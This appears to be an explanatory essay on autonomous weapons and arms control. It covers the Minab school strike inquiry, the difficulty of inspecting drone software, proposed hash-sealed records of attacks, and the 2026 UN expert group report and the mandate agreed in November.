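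A strike in Iran shows how much a state's own inquiry can add. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign, a missile destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing well over a hundred people, most of them children. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but journalists and open-source investigators then identified an American Tomahawk cruise missile in a video of an attack on the naval base next to the school. Older satellite pictures showed that the school building had once been part of the base and that a fence had separated the two for years.

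In March the New York Times reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found US forces responsible. According to people briefed on it, officers had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and it was unclear why nobody had rechecked the data. The Pentagon put a general from outside the responsible command in charge of a fuller investigation.

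The reported findings concern old data and a missed check, and do not attribute the choice of the school to AI. Many people suspected AI because press reports said that American forces were using AI software, including Anthropic's Claude, to help process targets in the campaign. Software might have passed on the old entry without flagging it, but the public evidence does not show that it did. A Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because it flies to a target that people have given it.

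The inquiry reached a conclusion that embarrassed its own government, which suggests that self-investigation is not always a cover-up. But outsiders had already found strong evidence of whose missile it was, which made denial difficult, and the public learned the findings from a newspaper's sources. Only the military could explain why the missile had gone there. After an autonomous strike on a bus, satellite pictures would show the burnt-out bus but not why the weapon hit it. The reason might be a match score that existed for a fraction of a second in a computer that has since been destroyed.

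### Two drones that look the same

Checks between states have worked best on large objects. Under New START, a treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons that expired in 2026, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors can't count autonomy in the same way, because two drones may differ only in their software. A technician can turn one into the other in minutes, so an inspector who approved a drone could say very little about it a day later.

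A few physical features help outsiders judge whether a person controls a drone. A missing antenna suggests that the drone has no pilot after launch. Having an antenna does not prove that a pilot is in control, because the same drone can have a pilot on one flight and choose its own targets on the next. A treaty could require an antenna and a working abort link on every attack drone, and inspectors could check for both, but they would still not know whether the crew intended to use the link.

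Researchers have proposed more technical checks for agreements about advanced AI. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested having chips in data centres regularly save copies of the network they are training. Inspectors could later repeat parts of the training to check whether the results matched what the developer had declared. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify such agreements. Some rely on security features in the chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues noted that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under pressure.

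Both proposals are about training that takes very large numbers of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. But an engineer can train software to recognise vehicles on one good desktop computer, and the drone can run it on a cheap module like the Jetson Orin. Whistleblowers would be more useful here than chip monitoring, because a programmer knows if an officer has asked for petrol stations to be added to the target list. A state with nothing to hide gives up little secrecy by allowing whistleblowing, but a state with something to hide can imprison the programmer.

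Some of the hardware ideas could also work on a drone. Many modern chips can sign a digital statement of which software they loaded at start-up. An inspector could compare this statement with a register of approved versions to identify the version without seeing the code. A state could cheat by adding a second, undeclared computer, or by building some of its drones with chips that sign nothing.

### Sealed records of each attack

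The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different approach in 2013, in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour limits on these weapons. They wanted states to be able to prove, under a treaty banning autonomous weapons, that a person had controlled each attack. Instead of inspecting the weapons, outsiders would check records of how the army had used them. In outline, the scheme works like this:

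1. The control station records what the operator saw and did before and during the attack, and who was accountable for it.
2. A computer turns the record into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel of the video would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.
3. The state sends the hash to an international body straight away and keeps the record itself secret.
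4. If someone later questions the attack, the state shows the record to inspectors, who calculate its hash again. If the two match, nobody has altered the record since the state sent the first one.

The scheme would reveal little until somebody asked to see a record, but some information would leak without further precautions. If a record contained only a target's coordinates, an enemy could try every possible location until one produced the same hash, so the state would have to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. A stream of hashes sent during a battle would also show how many attacks were under way. To avoid this, the state could combine a whole day's hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one hash was left to send. With 1,024 records, it could later prove that any one of them belonged to that day by revealing ten other hashes. It could fill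 empty places with dummy records to hide the number of attacks.

Opening the records is riskier, because each one shows an enemy what the army's sensors can see and how its crews work. Suppose a state has sealed 10,000 records and 1% of them show an attack that broke the rules. Inspectors who opened 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. That is a lot of video to hand over during a war, even to a neutral body. Opening only the records of disputed attacks would reveal much less about the army, but it would miss violations that left no one able to complain.

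A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since it was sealed, but the record could have been false from the start. A state could film an actor at a control desk while software chose the target, and seal the film on time. It could also fly some drones without making any records. Outsiders would need independent evidence of an attack's time and place before they could ask for its record and discover that there was none. In a war where both sides fly similar drones, the state could then deny that the drone was its own.

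If a treaty allowed autonomous weapons within limits, the most useful record would be the launch log, because activation is the last decision a person makes. The state could seal the target profile, area and time limit for every launch, and register the hash of every approved software version. An enemy who recovered an unexploded drone could then calculate the hash of its software and look for it in the register. If it was missing, the state would have to explain why, although it could accuse the enemy of tampering. The check would also work with encrypted software, as long as every drone carried the same encrypted file.

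Inspectors who wanted to measure false matches would need to run the software, and anyone who can run it can also learn how to fool it. They could reduce that risk by running it on a sealed computer that reports only the error rate, with test pictures that neither side had seen. Nobody has persuaded a state at war to accept anything like this. The technology is probably easier than getting a state to agree, since banks and software companies already use hashes.

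### What the expert group adopted in September

Diplomats in Geneva have concentrated on the rules rather than on how to check compliance. The expert group met for ten days in each of the last three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report contains "elements of an instrument", which are non-binding building blocks for a possible agreement.

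The group's Dutch chair called them a "monumental result". Austria said they were well below its expectations, because a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had gone. Both remarks are in the United Nations transcript of a meeting held a few days later. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Drafts before the final week | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
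| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No separate prohibition |
| Making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States must refrain | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required | Removed |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | Limited | Removed |
| Legal review after modifications | Included | Removed |
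| Control and human judgement | Required, with detailed measures | Required, with fewer measures |
| Human accountability | Cannot pass to machines | Kept |

The definition remained, and the chair strengthened it by reading an explanation into the record on the last afternoon. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or main function. It excludes a weapon that strikes only a specific group of targets the attackers have chosen themselves, such as one particular formation, but includes a weapon whose software chooses among the members of a class.

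A definition based on capability would settle some arguments about the Molniya drone. If its software could pick out petrol stations by type, the drone would count as autonomous even when the crew had chosen the station. The definition also suits inspectors, who can test what software does more easily than they can find out what a general intended. Its weakness is that a piloted drone with a good camera and computer could become an autonomous weapon after a single software download.

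The final version dropped the December draft's ban on using an autonomous weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. In August the ICRC had listed that ban among the provisions that states had to keep. Brazil said afterwards that the final version failed to recognise an obligation already in existing law. The older rule against indiscriminate attacks still applies, and Panama put on record that nobody could read the elements as weakening it. But a written ban would have made it harder for a government to argue that an unpredictable weapon is lawful until proven otherwise.

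The group agreed that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment". At the start of that week, Human Rights Watch had asked in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) for the word "human" to go with both nouns. Unless "human" also applies to "control", a state could argue that software provides some of the control. Italy said that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly", and Turkey stated that the text does not require constant direct control. The ICRC regretted that the report mostly recalls general principles and gives little specific guidance to the people who develop and use these weapons.

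The July draft called for testing in realistic and variable surroundings, and for weapons whose selection of targets was adequately predictable and reliable. The final text has a weaker requirement, that people can understand the use and expected effects of a weapon in different circumstances. The chair had already weakened this requirement on 3 September. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". An army could meet this requirement by providing a good manual, even if nobody read it. France said the technical details of testing still needed work.

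The report affirms that responsibility for decisions about these weapons cannot pass to a machine. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had welcomed this principle in March but added that accountability means little without meaningful human control. In its December draft, the GGE on LAWS had also told states to set up effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. In September the chair reduced one of the draft's closing paragraphs, on accountability, to its essence so as not to interfere in "internal matters".

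The loss of traceability may matter most to outsiders, since traceability would have helped investigators link a wrong strike to a design fault, a setting or an order. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. It adds that the final version refers only to international humanitarian law, while earlier drafts covered international law more broadly. That would make the text less relevant to police forces, which mostly operate under human rights law.

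### What the governments wanted

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. Brazil, working with Norway and Ireland, had delivered a joint statement for 47 states, and Algeria had delivered a similar one for the African parties. Brazil wanted a legally binding protocol and said that more talks alone would be unacceptable. Norway argued that negotiators could settle the missing points while experts met alongside them, as the CCW had done for unexploded munitions in the early 2000s.

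The ICRC wanted a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. It told the September meeting that the expert group's mandate was over.

The United States praised the September text and asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, and smaller groups for technical and legal questions, such as when a modified weapon needs a new review. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to these weapons, to help build confidence. This idea is modest, but few other American proposals would give outsiders any information.

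Russia said the expert group should remain a forum for discussion and that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. China welcomed the report and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, without saying what it should contain. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China maintains a rhetorical commitment to human control but leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

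Turkey ruled out more than the others. It said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, and that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Turkey has a large drone industry, so it has commercial as well as military secrets to protect. Its statement would exclude most ways of letting an inspector look inside the software, but not sealed records, which reveal no code.

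### The decision of 21 November

The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The talks overran into the early hours of 21 November. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia prolonged the talks to obstruct tighter limits, that the United States did not support binding rules, and that more than 100 states favoured a treaty.

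Because the CCW decides by consensus and some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

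Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call the month before to negotiate an instrument, Anews reports.

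Both reactions are reasonable. The group's old mandate was to list the elements of an instrument, and its new one is to produce the instrument, which is real progress after more than a decade. But the states that blocked the word "negotiate" must also agree to whatever the group develops, and nothing in the mandate makes their agreement more likely in 2028 than it was in 2026.

Procedural disagreements also kept the conference from the more basic task of reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, which Nakamitsu called disappointing. Having states inspect one another's software would be far more intrusive than such a review.

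### No inspectors in any draft

Neither the drafts nor the delegations' accounts of the adopted text describe any outside verification. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices on legal reviews, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Its incident investigations were internal. The automatic English transcript of France's speech in September does list "verification measures" among the report's contents. This is probably a translation error, because the French word *contrôle* can mean control or checking, and no other delegation mentioned such measures.

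Even the strongest supporters of a treaty have put other goals ahead of verification. In August the ICRC asked states to add two provisions, one banning autonomous weapons that target people and the other restricting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature, but neither would create an inspector. This is understandable, since states that cannot agree on a rule are unlikely to agree on who should enforce it, and a demand for access to software would give opponents another reason to refuse.

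Some smaller steps would reveal almost nothing secret. India suggested that states use the CCW to discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home. During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops in which delegates applied the law to realistic scenarios with autonomous weapons. If governments published their lawyers' answers to the same scenarios, outsiders could compare how strictly each government interprets the law without learning anything about its weapons. But the answers would not show whether the lawyers are as strict when they review a real weapon that their own ministry wants.

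### A treaty without verification

The ICRC (2026) argues that treaties have succeeded in banning or restricting the worst weapons, and names biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But these treaties differ in how compliance is checked. The chemical weapons treaty has a permanent organisation with its own inspectors, while the biological weapons treaty has no such organisation, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

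The mine treaty is the most encouraging precedent. It has no permanent inspectors and relies mostly on states' annual reports and monitoring published by campaigners. Its members have nevertheless destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and some states outside it have also cut back. But mines are easier to monitor than software, because deminers and doctors find out when somebody has used them. States can also leave the treaty when they feel threatened, as five of Russia's neighbours did between December 2025 and February 2026.

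Singapore said in September that many states see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that one without the states that lead in developing and using these weapons would hardly be effective. A treaty would not bind Russia if it refused to join, and one signed by Brazil, Austria and Ireland would not have protected anyone in Zaporizhzhia. Such a treaty could still affect the supply of parts if its members agreed not to sell them for prohibited weapons. Armenia had asked for the September text to cover transfers and diversion, but the revised draft did not.

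States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did to ban mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, South Korea and India all warned against splitting the work between forums. Their concern is reasonable, because a separate treaty might let the main military powers ignore the subject. But if every agreement has to include those powers, any one of them can keep the rules weak.

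How much a treaty could achieve without inspectors depends partly on its wording. Investigators can tell from wreckage whether a drone had a self-destruct mechanism, and sometimes which classes of object its software would attack, but not whether a commander exercised "control and human judgment". If a treaty prohibited weapons that target people, finding "person" on the software's list of targets would be strong evidence of a violation, whatever the crew knew. If it allowed attacks only on military objectives by nature, finding "bus" or "petrol station" would also be strong evidence. The CCW's rule on mines can be checked in a similar way, because anyone with enough captured mines can test whether they switch themselves off in time.

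A state could evade such rules by giving meaningless names to the classes its software recognizes, or by encrypting the list of them. Meaningless names would not hide much, because investigators could show the software pictures and see what it reacts to. Encryption would stop them, and a treaty could hardly forbid it, since an army that left its software readable would show the enemy how to fool it.
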